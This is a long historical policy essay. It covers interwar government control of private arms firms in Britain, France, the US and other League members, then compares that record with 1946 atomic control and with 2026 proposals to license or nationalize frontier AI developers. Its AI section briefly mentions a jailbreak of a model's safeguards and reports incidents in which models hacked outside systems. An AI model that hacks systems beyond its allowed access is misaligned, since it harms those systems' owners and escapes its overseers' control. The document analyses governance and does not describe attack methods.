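Ministers responded to the American draft by doubting the use of "pressing forward with any isolated aspect of the armaments problem". They would first seek a convention on publishing defence spending, and if that failed they saw no purpose in reopening the question of manufacture. The Commons debated private arms manufacture on 26 May 1937, two days before Neville Chamberlain replaced Baldwin. The policy did not change, and in December the Foreign Office sent the White Paper to the League as a statement of the government's conclusions.

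### The Ministry of Supply and the war

The government created a Ministry of Supply in 1939, after refusing to do so for two years. The ministry fell short of what the Commission had asked for, because it mainly equipped the army and the Admiralty kept control of its own supplies. Arming All Sides argues that the ministry came too late to help rearmament much. Miller thinks the officials who planned supply under the older system did a broadly effective job with the tools they had. He blames the Cabinet for not acting early enough on their advice about bottlenecks, which made warships slower to build and more expensive. A supply minister might have pressed that advice harder, but could not have made the Cabinet spend money.

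Historians also differ on whether the Commission mattered. Anderson stresses that an inquiry meant to protect the government ended up criticizing it for lax control of arms sales. Packard, who studies the ministries in the same years, finds much less effect. Officials rarely accepted that the arms trade was immoral, and they believed the League's plans for international control were a far greater danger to British security. Neither public anger nor export regulation seriously hurt the manufacturers. The White Paper supports Packard on policy, since the government mostly kept its existing arrangements. All seven commissioners rejected a ban on the private trade, which makes it harder to accept Arming All Sides' suggestion that Britain had come close to one. Arming All Sides attributes their decision partly to Hankey's warnings about national security, but they ignored him on exports and on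 the supply ministry, so they were not simply deferring to him.

The Second World War confirmed that Britain would need private industry, but it did not test a state monopoly, because Britain had never set one up. Vickers-Armstrongs and Hawker-Siddeley together made nearly half of all military aircraft, according to the official war history on ibiblio. State production also grew enormously, and at its peak 43 Royal Ordnance Factories employed more than 300,000 workers, nearly a fifth of everyone working on Ministry of Supply contracts. Another part of the same history suggests that political opposition to private manufacture may have led the War Office to give these factories a larger role in its plans than it otherwise would have.

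## 1935–1939: nationalization in France and control by national law

Among democracies with large arms industries, France was the main one to nationalize part of its industry between the wars. The Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and the more moderate Radicals, won the elections in spring 1936 and enacted the nationalization law of 11 August. The United States, Sweden and Switzerland left their arms firms in private hands and supervised them through national law.

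### The Popular Front's reasons

The alliance had promised voters that it would nationalize the war industries and end private dealing in arms. Chapman (1990), in *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry*, finds that the policy had support well beyond the left. Veterans' associations saw private arms makers as "merchants of death", and many people still resented the profits of the First World War. Even centre-right politicians would accept nationalization if it was limited to arms, since the French state had long run its own arsenals. Many Socialists also wanted to nationalize the railways, mines and insurance companies, but the Radicals and Communists limited the common programme to defence.

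In its introduction to the bill, the government argued that France's example would encourage other countries to organize national control. It said the Geneva talks had shown that governments could not regulate arms production internationally until each had such control at home, which it called "the primary condition". Without international regulation, it added, nobody could hope to stop the arms race. The League of Nations later printed this argument.

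France came closer than any other large producing country to adopting the precondition theory as official policy. But the theory's condition was national control, which the law provided through licences and inspection as well as ownership, so a government could have accepted the whole argument without nationalizing any factories.

Édouard Daladier, the minister of national defence and war, gave more practical reasons when he appeared before the Senate's finance committee on 5 August. According to the French Senate's *Procès-verbaux* (1936), he explained that one of the 1935 decrees let officials supervise firms with state contracts, but not those that worked only for other customers. He wanted to supervise them all, including a large cartridge factory at Mulhouse with German directors.

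He also complained about prices and delays. Medium tanks had cost more than 600,000 francs each when only one firm made them, but the price fell to 300,000 when other firms began to compete. State arsenals had kept the artillery programme on schedule, while private firms were two or three months late with some weapons, including tanks.

This evidence supports nationalization less strongly than Daladier suggested. The price of tanks fell because private firms competed, and one senator pointed out that the early price had to cover development costs. The delays followed the great strikes of June 1936, which spread through private defence works but did not reach the arsenals. Daladier used that difference as another argument for nationalization, but delays that followed strikes are poor evidence of how private firms normally performed.

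He sounded different in the full Senate a few days later. The Evening Star's *Manufacture of Arms* (1936) quotes him as saying that France wanted to show the world it intended to control arms manufacture, and adding, "let those who want peace show it by following our example".

### What the law allowed

The law gave ministers until 31 March 1937 to expropriate all or part of any business that made or sold war material. War material meant firearms and ammunition, fighting aircraft, warships, military vehicles and equipment for protection against gas. Ministers could act by decree. A senator had asked Pierre Cot, the air minister, to submit each purchase to parliament for approval, but Cot refused because he expected financiers to use the delay to lobby the deputies.

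Owners would receive what their works were worth on the day of expropriation, with no added profit. If the owner and the government could not agree on a price within a month, each would appoint an arbitrator. A third arbitrator would decide if those two disagreed, and either side could appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The government could take over a factory immediately if it made an inventory and paid a provisional sum. Senators had objected to an earlier version that would have let the government take possession before paying anything.

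Manufacturers that remained private needed a five-year licence, which the state could cancel at any time if they broke the rules. Sales and publicity agents also needed authorization, so the law covered some of the people whom critics had accused of bribing officials and planting newspaper stories. Inspectors from the defence ministries checked firms' equipment, output and profits on site.

### What the ministries took

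The Spectator's *The Private Manufacture of Arms* (1936) reported that Daladier intended to take over the whole of any firm that made only arms, and part of any firm that also made other goods. Each of the three defence ministries then used the nationalization law differently.

| Ministry | What it took | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| War | Nine munitions firms or workshops, which became state arsenals | The civilian business of companies such as Schneider and Renault |
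| Navy | Two minor firms | The shipyards |
| Air | About 80 percent of airframe manufacturing, and the Lorraine engine works | Most engine making and most design of new aircraft |

These are Chapman's figures. The French government counted twelve land and naval works, not eleven, perhaps because it grouped the workshops differently. It listed Schneider, Renault, Brandt and Hotchkiss among the owners affected. At Le Creusot the state took only the workshops and machinery that Schneider used for war material. Newspapers expected the company to move large foreign orders to the Škoda works in Czechoslovakia, which it controlled and which were outside French jurisdiction.

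Much of what the Air Ministry left in private hands stayed there because the ministry could not afford to buy it. Cot had asked for 400 million francs and received 270 million, while the shares of one engine maker, Gnome et Rhône, were worth 231 million. He bought small stakes in that company and its rival Hispano-Suiza, enough to put officials on their boards but not to control the companies.

Cot grouped the airframe factories into five regional companies, and added a sixth at Toulouse after workers there campaigned for it. The state was to own two-thirds of the shares and private investors the rest. He chose this arrangement partly because his ministry had too few engineers to run the industry itself and so needed the leading designers, especially Henry Potez and Marcel Bloch.

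Potez and Bloch profited considerably from nationalization. Compensation for their property is estimated at 65 million francs for Potez and 27.3 million for Bloch. Each then ran a national company for 300,000 francs a year, kept a private design office and collected fees on aircraft that the state companies built from his designs. The ban on profiting from expropriation applied to the sale of the factories, but not to these later contracts.

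Cot had told the senators that he meant to preserve both competition and profit. The national companies would earn 10 percent above their costs, and managers would share the proceeds. The companies would therefore try to win as many orders as possible by building better aircraft more cheaply. But critics of private manufacture had blamed this same pursuit of orders for war scares and bribery. Cot was relying on public control to prevent those abuses while he left much of the incentive in place.

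He also wanted to sell more aircraft abroad. He said French companies had been undercutting one another in foreign markets and that a joint sales office would help them win customers back. The ministry set up the office as part of its reforms. The Popular Front had promised to end private commerce in arms, and for these companies it did so by having the state take over their sales.

### Disarmament or rearmament

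In September 1936 Blum's government adopted a rearmament programme of 14 billion francs over four years. The Spectator's *The Arms Commission's Findings* (1936) observed in mid-October that France had taken the power to nationalize but had made little use of it. Ministers issued the expropriation decrees between October 1936 and March 1937, so they chose which factories to nationalize after the government had decided to rearm.

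The people in charge of nationalization were also in charge of rearmament. Cot's new air force plan required 2,400 aircraft by June 1940, and he thought the industry could not supply them in its existing form. Garraud calls Daladier, who had carried the nationalization bill, the main author of French rearmament. Many aircraft workers also wanted more weapons, at least for the Spanish Republic, which was fighting a military revolt. Workers at Bloch's factory in Courbevoie asked to work unpaid on Saturdays to build aircraft cheaply for Spain.

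Disarmament remained part of the official case for the law. In August 1937 the government wrote a note on it for the League, claiming that France had "fulfilled the primary condition for setting up international supervision of war industries". The claim had some basis, because a new General Inspectorate gathered statistics from every arms maker, and its tasks included preparing material for international inspectors if a treaty ever created them. In 1932 the French government had told the League that it had no information on total private production, so it was now much better placed to make promises about its industry.

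The note was written for an audience in Geneva, and no treaty was near. Disarmament still helped to justify supervision in 1937, but there is little sign that it influenced which factories the government took over or what they made. France had also nationalized less than it once asked of others at Geneva, since the note described expropriation as the most thorough solution but neither possible nor desirable for all private industry.

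### Did nationalization delay the aircraft?

The air force received 569 aircraft in 1936 and 418 in 1937. Critics had predicted a drop like this. Georges Houard, editor of the aviation newspaper *Les Ailes*, had warned that nationalization would destroy competition and invention. After the defeat of 1940, the Vichy regime prosecuted Blum and Daladier for leaving France unprepared, and cited the nationalizations as part of its case.

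Chapman accepts that the takeover disrupted work in 1937, as officials made inventories, reorganized plants and moved staff, but he does not think the fall in deliveries discredits the policy. More than half of the aircraft delivered that year were bombers, which he calls a breakthrough for the air force, and in the second half of the year the national companies began building fast new models. Cot said that a private firm needed 40 percent more time and 20 percent more money than a national company to build the same bomber. This comparison covers only one type of aircraft and comes from the minister whose policy was under attack.

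The stronger argument for nationalization is that once the state owned most of the airframe factories, it could place orders and invest without worrying about whether each small firm would survive. Before that, air ministers had tried since 1928, with little success, to persuade many small manufacturers to merge and modernize. Chapman finds that the full benefits of nationalization appeared only in 1938–39, when the government finally committed enough money to rearmament.

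*State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939* similarly attributes the state's move into manufacturing and banking in 1936 to the plain failure of private initiative. It adds that after the Popular Front's defeat, the government helped employers win the wage disputes of 1938–39 and restore their profits in return for their cooperation in national defence. The state still depended on private industry, and it secured that cooperation partly at the workers' expense.

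On this evidence, nationalization probably delayed some aircraft in 1937 and made the later expansion easier. The size of either effect is hard to judge because the forty-hour week, new aircraft types and changing budgets affected output in the same years. Both sides of the dispute judged nationalization by how many weapons it produced, which shows how far the debate had moved from the League's concern with supervising private manufacturers.

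### The Soviet comparison

The Soviet Union had no private arms firms. Its state factories expanded rapidly in the 1930s, especially after Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and Hitler took power in Germany in 1933. By the middle of the decade they were making thousands of tanks and aircraft a year.

A country can therefore arm on a huge scale without shareholders, commissions or dividends. This is strong evidence against the claim that arms races need private profit. Soviet leaders feared attack and controlled the economy, so they could order factories to produce more without anyone having to lobby them.

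The comparison is much weaker evidence about how private firms behave elsewhere. The Soviet build-up does not show that Krupp's bribes were harmless or that American shipbuilders had no influence on Congress. A supporter of abolition could also argue that the Soviet Union was reacting to rearmament in capitalist countries, where profit might still have played a part. Japan complicates this argument because the state owned most of its arms works, but Germany had relied mostly on private firms. A proper test of the theory would require every major power to have abolished private manufacture.

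The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of ownership, because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship with a planned economy, no free press and no elected opposition. Its managers answered to officials who set production targets, and they had their own reasons to please the people placing the orders. France is a somewhat better test because it kept its parliament and much of its private industry. But its government nationalized and rearmed within a few months, so the French case cannot show what nationalization would have done in a calmer period.

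In January 1938 the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, told the League that Soviet law already provided for supervision because arms manufacture and trade were a state monopoly, but he gave no production figures. The monopoly let Moscow know what Soviet factories were making, but it did not give other governments, such as Romania's or Poland's, that information.

### The American Munitions Control Board

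The United States chose a much lighter form of control. In the Neutrality Act of August 1935, Congress created a National Munitions Control Board, which it kept when it revised the Act in May 1937. The Secretary of State chaired the Board, whose other members were the secretaries of the Treasury, War, Navy and Commerce. The Board had to meet only once a year, and the State Department did most of the administration.

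Under the 1937 text, which the League of Nations reprinted, the system worked as follows:

1. Anyone in the business of making, importing or exporting arms had to register with the Secretary of State and list the weapons involved. Registration lasted five years and cost $500, or $100 for businesses with sales under $50,000 a year.
2. Registered businesses had to keep records of imports, exports and manufacture for export, and let the Secretary of State's representatives inspect them.
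3. Every export or import of arms needed a licence.
4. The Board reported to Congress each year, naming every registered business and giving full information about the licences.

The government also refused to buy arms from anyone who had not registered. This was probably a more effective threat than the fee, since few arms makers would want to lose the army and navy as customers.

The Secretary of State had to license an export unless it would break the Act, another American law or a treaty, so he could not refuse a sale merely because he thought it unwise. But when the President proclaimed under the Act that a foreign war or civil conflict was under way, existing licences to export arms to the countries he named lapsed automatically. Congress was now using licences to protect American neutrality, although American officials in the 1920s had feared that licensing arms sales would compromise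 it.

The Act regulated sales abroad much more closely than production at home. A company that sold only to the US Army had to register, but it did not need a manufacturing licence, and the record-keeping rules did not cover its domestic work. The system did not limit how much any firm could make.

In November 1937 the United States told the League that its law would enable it to comply with "practically all" of the draft articles produced at Geneva in April 1935, which had not become a treaty. This was true of much of the information the draft required. The government knew what it had ordered from American firms and learned about exports through the licences, so it could have passed on the details. But the claim was somewhat overstated, because the majority's draft also required licences to manufacture and allowed international inspectors to check governments' reports, and the munitions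 control section of American law provided for neither.

### The League asks for national laws

On 30 September 1937 the League's Assembly asked members to consider national laws of this kind. It described such laws, together with a proposed convention on publishing defence spending, as a first step towards a general disarmament treaty. In 1930 governments had said that even licences must wait for that treaty, but after the treaty failed the Assembly wanted licences to come first.

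By March 1938 nineteen governments had sent replies, and five more had only acknowledged the letter. Germany, Italy and Japan were not among them. Ecuador replied that it had no arms factories to supervise. Canada had given itself the power to register arms makers but had not used it, because it had almost no arms industry and assumed that the principal powers would also have to act. Hungary refused to take a position until it had equal rights in armaments. Britain sent its White Paper of May 1937.

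Sweden reported one of the most complete systems of state control without state ownership. From 1935 a private company needed permission to make war material, and the government could withdraw it at will. Firms with substantial foreign ownership could not get permission. From 1936 sales agents also needed authorization, which few of the League's earlier drafts had required. A War Material Inspectorate supervised the companies and agents, and the government said it knew which firms made arms, how much of each kind they produced and where the exports went.

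If that was accurate, the Swedish government knew about every kind of war material, whereas Belgium's testing centre at Liège covered only firearms. But the permits did not apply to state factories, and most of the information went only to the Swedish government. Neighbouring countries would have had to rely on what the government chose to publish to learn how many guns Sweden was making.

In Switzerland, campaigners proposed a constitutional amendment that would have reserved arms manufacture to the federal government, which could grant temporary concessions to Swiss companies with no ties to foreign arms firms. Inspectors would have been allowed to enter those companies' premises at any time, read their letters and question their staff. Parliament recommended a milder text that kept the state monopoly on gunpowder and required federal permission to make or trade in other arms. The voters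 and cantons adopted Parliament's version on 20 February 1938.

Belgium reported only that it had appointed a royal commissioner to study the matter. The sponsors of a later bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives argued that control measures, however strict, would always be insufficient. They regarded the French law of 1936 as the high point of a general prewar movement towards state control.

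The convention on defence spending, the other half of the Assembly's first step, had even less chance of success. Britain and France would accept it only if the principal military powers did too. Litvinov pointed out in his reply that Japan had refused on 27 August 1937, a month before the Assembly voted, to publish its spending in the proposed form.

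## 1946–2026: state control from atomic energy to frontier AI

In 1946 five consultants to a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson argued that governments could not control the atomic bomb unless they put the plants that made it under international ownership. At Geneva, only Turkey had made the same argument about arms. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity authority, chaired the consultants.

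In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues considered it unrealistic to rely on an agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, even one backed by inspectors. A country that mined uranium and ran reactors for electricity would already have much of what it needed for a bomb. Governments would compete to build these plants, and inspectors would have to guess whether a lawful plant had an unlawful purpose. The consultants wrote of "the impossibility of policing the resulting competition through inspection alone".

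The consultants therefore wanted an international authority to take over the dangerous work, chiefly the mines and the plants that made bomb material. Any government that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge its motives. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. National ownership would not have solved the problem, because the work was dangerous whether "nations or their citizens" carried it out. Three of the five consultants were company executives, so hostility to private profit hardly explains the plan.

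Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan was never adopted. The consultants who drafted the original plan had accepted that it would end the American monopoly sooner. One explanation in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use nuclear history, is that Moscow still saw the plan as an attempt to secure an American advantage.

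Both countries then built bombs under state monopolies, which is further evidence that national ownership does not restrain an arms race. Later treaties limited nuclear weapons without putting any plant under international ownership. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that some of the treaties' inspection systems had strong records. The consultants were therefore too pessimistic about inspection in general, but they may have been right about 1946, when a handful of hidden bombs could have decided a war.

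### An American framework nobody can read

Private companies train the most capable AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading frontier AI developers. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also make frontier models.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose strong hacking abilities alarmed officials. President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, but on 2 June he signed one of his own. Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for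 up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. This part of the order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models.

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

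The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

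The likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to firms selling chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners everywhere from a previously uncontrolled product.

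On 27 June Anthropic said it could restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run critical infrastructure. The government lifted the remaining controls three days later. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had agreed to add filters against harmful requests, give the government access to models before release, and share what it learned about jailbreaks and misuse.

Meanwhile OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

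Fortune (2026) reported that the leading companies agreed to the finished framework at the White House in early August, but that the administration decided not to publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

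### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. He argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. People with different politics agree with him. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation had predicted de facto licensing when Trump signed the order, and by 26 June considered the prediction correct, according to the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, adds that the government can use its purchasing rules to impose the mandate that the order disclaims.

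The administration can cite the text of the order and the companies' agreement to the framework. But OpenAI waited for approval before launching GPT-5.6, and Anthropic could not lawfully have ignored the June directive, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description of those weeks. It is harder to say whether the term describes the system since August, because the rules are secret.

If this is licensing, it gives officials much more discretion than interwar licensing did. Britain's Admiralty could refuse to license a warship only to enforce a published treaty, and the American law of 1935 specified when the Secretary of State had to allow an arms export. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that Trump's order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The secrecy is also the opposite of what the League meant by publicity. Some U.S.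 states have made reporting compulsory instead. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

### Licensing by statute

Several critics of the June directive want a proper licensing power. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the lack of rules. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The best argument for this approach is that the government could still stop a dangerous model, but a president would find it harder to use that power against an enemy.

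The hard part of licensing is setting the standard for refusal. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who favours nationalization, attacked a draft bill of Anthropic's in October because regulators could block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion of damage. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he treats these thresholds as proof that the company is not humane. But any licensing law needs a threshold, and one that officials must justify would also protect developers from arbitrary refusals. Licensing AI also presents a free-speech problem that nobody raised about artillery. If American courts treat software or its output as speech under the First Amendment, a licensing law would need clear criteria and prompt decisions.

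### Public ownership

People now use "nationalization" as loosely as they used "control" after 1919. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly argues that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies.

The proposal that has gone furthest is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to levy a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and place the shares in a public fund. The government would get voting rights and equal representation on each board, so it could block decisions that hurt the public. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from books, code and conversations that belong to everyone, mostly without permission or payment. He put the fund's value at about $7 trillion when he introduced the bill in June, according to The Next Web (2026). Fortune (2026) reported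 that the bill had no cosponsors at the time.

President Trump has also spoken of taking stakes in AI companies, though voluntary ones, and said that making the public a partner "would be a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Altman privately pitched a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his plan. Interwar arms firms did not lobby to be nationalized, although Potez and Bloch benefited greatly from it. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and may therefore see a government shareholder as protection.

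Security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders object to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan from the left. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they expect that a government that owned half of the AI companies would remove regulations and suppress competition for them, because it would gain whenever they grew. They think corporate influence on government would increase. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the same point about small stakes, since 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. Tech Policy Press published a partial remedy, a hard rule that a public stake must never exempt a company from antitrust, liability or safety law.

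In August the same two authors nevertheless argued for fully nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes running the research like a national laboratory and the computing like a public water or electricity supply. The two positions are consistent because neither a laboratory nor a regulated utility has to maximize the value of its shares. Other supporters on the left disagree about how much public ownership would achieve. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI and should own it, while its *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a publicly owned industry.

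The strongest objection to public ownership is that it would concentrate power. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with a system of social control like China's. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute rejects outright ownership and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that officials would end up deciding which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

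### One national project, or a joint one

Other proposals come from researchers who worry more about catastrophe than about who gets the profits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes, as one scenario, a US national project comparable to the Manhattan Project. The government might nationalize developers, start its own project or form a partnership with companies. It would then have to prevent unauthorized development elsewhere. The paper suggests that centralization may be crucial for governments to keep their monopoly on violence once AI is powerful enough to threaten it.

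The government might not need to buy anything. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a state that monopolized the necessary computing power could in effect ban large training runs outside its own project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Such a ban would make violations easier to spot. In 1933, supporters of abolition claimed the same advantage for a state arms monopoly. Like that monopoly, the ban would not restrain a government that wanted to race.

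*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases its main argument on that weakness. It argues that national projects have an incentive to develop and deploy AI quickly for national advantage, and that other countries may fear that the country that owns the technology will use it against them. The paper favors a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies, which would be answerable to several democracies and could go more slowly if it had a clear lead.

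The history of the Baruch Plan suggests a problem with an American-led partnership. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. China would probably see such a partnership much as Moscow saw the plan. A truly international project would avoid that objection, but the two leading powers would first have to trust each other with the technology.

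*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would stop anyone, public or private, from building AI far more capable than people. The draft treaty is closer to the naval treaties than to the Acheson–Lilienthal report because it starts by specifying what nobody may build.

### Testing the interwar comparison

The published proposals draw on atomic energy, national laboratories and public utilities, and both Sanders and Schneier discuss Norway's oil wealth. The parallels with interwar arms firms are instead inferences from the records of the League and of the inquiries of the time, so they need some care. The draft treaty on superintelligence warns that its own precedents show that a plan can be carried out but not that it will work.

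In 1933, supporters of abolishing private arms manufacture thought arms firms depended on international tension for their sales. AI developers depend on it much less, because they sell mainly to businesses and individuals. Anthropic said "hundreds of millions of people" used the model it had to withdraw. Developers are under pressure to grow and to release models before their competitors do, which could make them careless without giving them an interest in war.

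Another difference is that in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking Congress for more safeguards, which the shipbuilders who hired Shearer never did. Ackerman reports a suspicion that companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products look powerful before they sell shares. Some may do so, but the League's 1921 list shows the danger of treating a suspicion as a finding. The parallel is more useful when applied to the remedy. Britain's Royal Commission expected governments that sold arms for profit to behave much like firms, and Schneier and Axios now make the same argument about AI without referring to the Commission.

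Delegates at Geneva found it much easier to separate military from civilian production for guns than for aircraft. A general-purpose AI model has no such dividing line. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak behind the June directive consisted essentially of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws, which people who defend computer systems do every day. When the company tightened its filters to regain access, it had to send some routine coding requests to an older model.

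Those who fear concentrated power have a stronger case against a state monopoly of frontier AI than Krupp's defenders had against a state monopoly of artillery. The government would control a tool that people use to write software, study and run businesses, whereas a monopoly of artillery would have left the rest of the engineering industry in private hands.

The American draft of 1934–35 kept inspectors away from manufacturing processes, which was workable because they could still learn something by counting finished guns. Counting AI models reveals almost nothing, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, and that has to be tested. Trump's order gives officials access to models for this purpose while protecting the developers' intellectual property. But the government keeps its own test classified, so other countries have little reason to trust the results.

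Computing hardware is a more promising target for inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes building mechanisms into AI chips that would let inspectors verify compliance with a treaty on large training runs. It focuses on chips because algorithms and data are harder to track. Large shipyards had the same advantage in 1922. The comparison weakens once training is over because a model, unlike a battleship such as the *Nelson*, can be copied, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far less hardware than it took to train.

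Secrecy may not last long either. The review of nuclear analogies describes the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that even with security like that at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its bomb, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. If he is right, nationalizing developers would delay rivals only briefly.

The interwar parallel is closest for countries without AI developers. Portugal, Romania and other importers had feared depending on foreign governments for their arms. On the evening of 12 June 2026, every foreign user of Anthropic's two best models lost access because of a decision in Washington. The AI companies were still private, so the event also supports the 1933 argument that importers already depended on the governments of arms-producing countries.

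Arms importers in the 1930s built their own factories, and some writers now propose that countries build their own AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, want Canada to direct its $2 billion computing programme towards an open public model instead of attracting private capital. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, propose a joint effort by middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan. A country can also keep copies of models whose developers let anyone download them, which costs less than stockpiling shells, but it cannot do this with a model that runs only on an American company's computers.

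In 1937 the British government refused to build state aircraft factories, partly because designs were changing quickly. Thierer makes essentially the same argument about AI. The argument has some force because officials who choose a technical approach too early may be stuck with it. But governments ran the project that built the atomic bomb, and Schneier cites spaceflight and nuclear power as successes of public research. Rapid change is a better argument against a slow or rigid public body than against public ownership in general.

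The speed of AI development also makes supervision difficult. The League spent years dividing weapons into categories, but the meaning of "frontier" changes with each new release. The June order lets one official set the threshold, which allows officials to keep up with the technology but prevents developers from knowing the standard in advance.

Interwar governments were the main buyers of arms, and they were reluctant to regulate their suppliers because they wanted to keep them in business. AI developers depend much less on government orders. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year in May 2026, even though it had been in dispute since February with its largest potential military customer over how the armed forces could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations,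 called a power play aimed at destroying it. Hegseth had also warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry.

Before 1914, critics accused arms firms of pressing weapons on governments, but in this case a firm refused its government's terms. Nationalization would have removed the company's ability to refuse and left the decision to the government, so private owners may not be the only danger. Still, the refusal did little to restrain the government, because another developer, OpenAI, soon signed a contract for classified work.

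Tillipman's point about purchasing also has an interwar precedent, since the American government refused to buy arms from unregistered companies. The threat of such a refusal would be weaker against an AI developer with hundreds of millions of other customers.

### Where the analogy fails

Interwar delegates debated whether governments could limit weapons while private firms made them. They took for granted what a limit would look like, such as 35,000 tons for a battleship or a fixed number of field guns. Governments have not agreed on what a limit on AI would look like. A treaty could cap the computing power used in a training run, but the cap would need constant revision because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount.

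International bodies would also struggle to deal with the companies directly. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that organizations like the UN are often ill-suited to private participants and sometimes vehemently opposed to them. The League had the same limitation. The naval treaties worked because Parliament turned Britain's promise into a law that bound its shipyards. An AI treaty would need similar national laws to bind companies, but it would not require governments to own them.

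The largest difference is that arms control assumes a person decides to use the weapon. Senator Sanders mentions a fear that AI smarter than people could "function independently", and Conner refers to recent incidents in which models hacked outside systems. A battleship on the slipway was harmless, so the Admiralty could wait to look at the plans until a yard applied for its licence. A model may do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, so the American framework, which gives officials access for up to 30 days before release, could come too late. Inspectors would have to see the work in progress, which the French had asked for and the American draft of 1934–35 ruled out.
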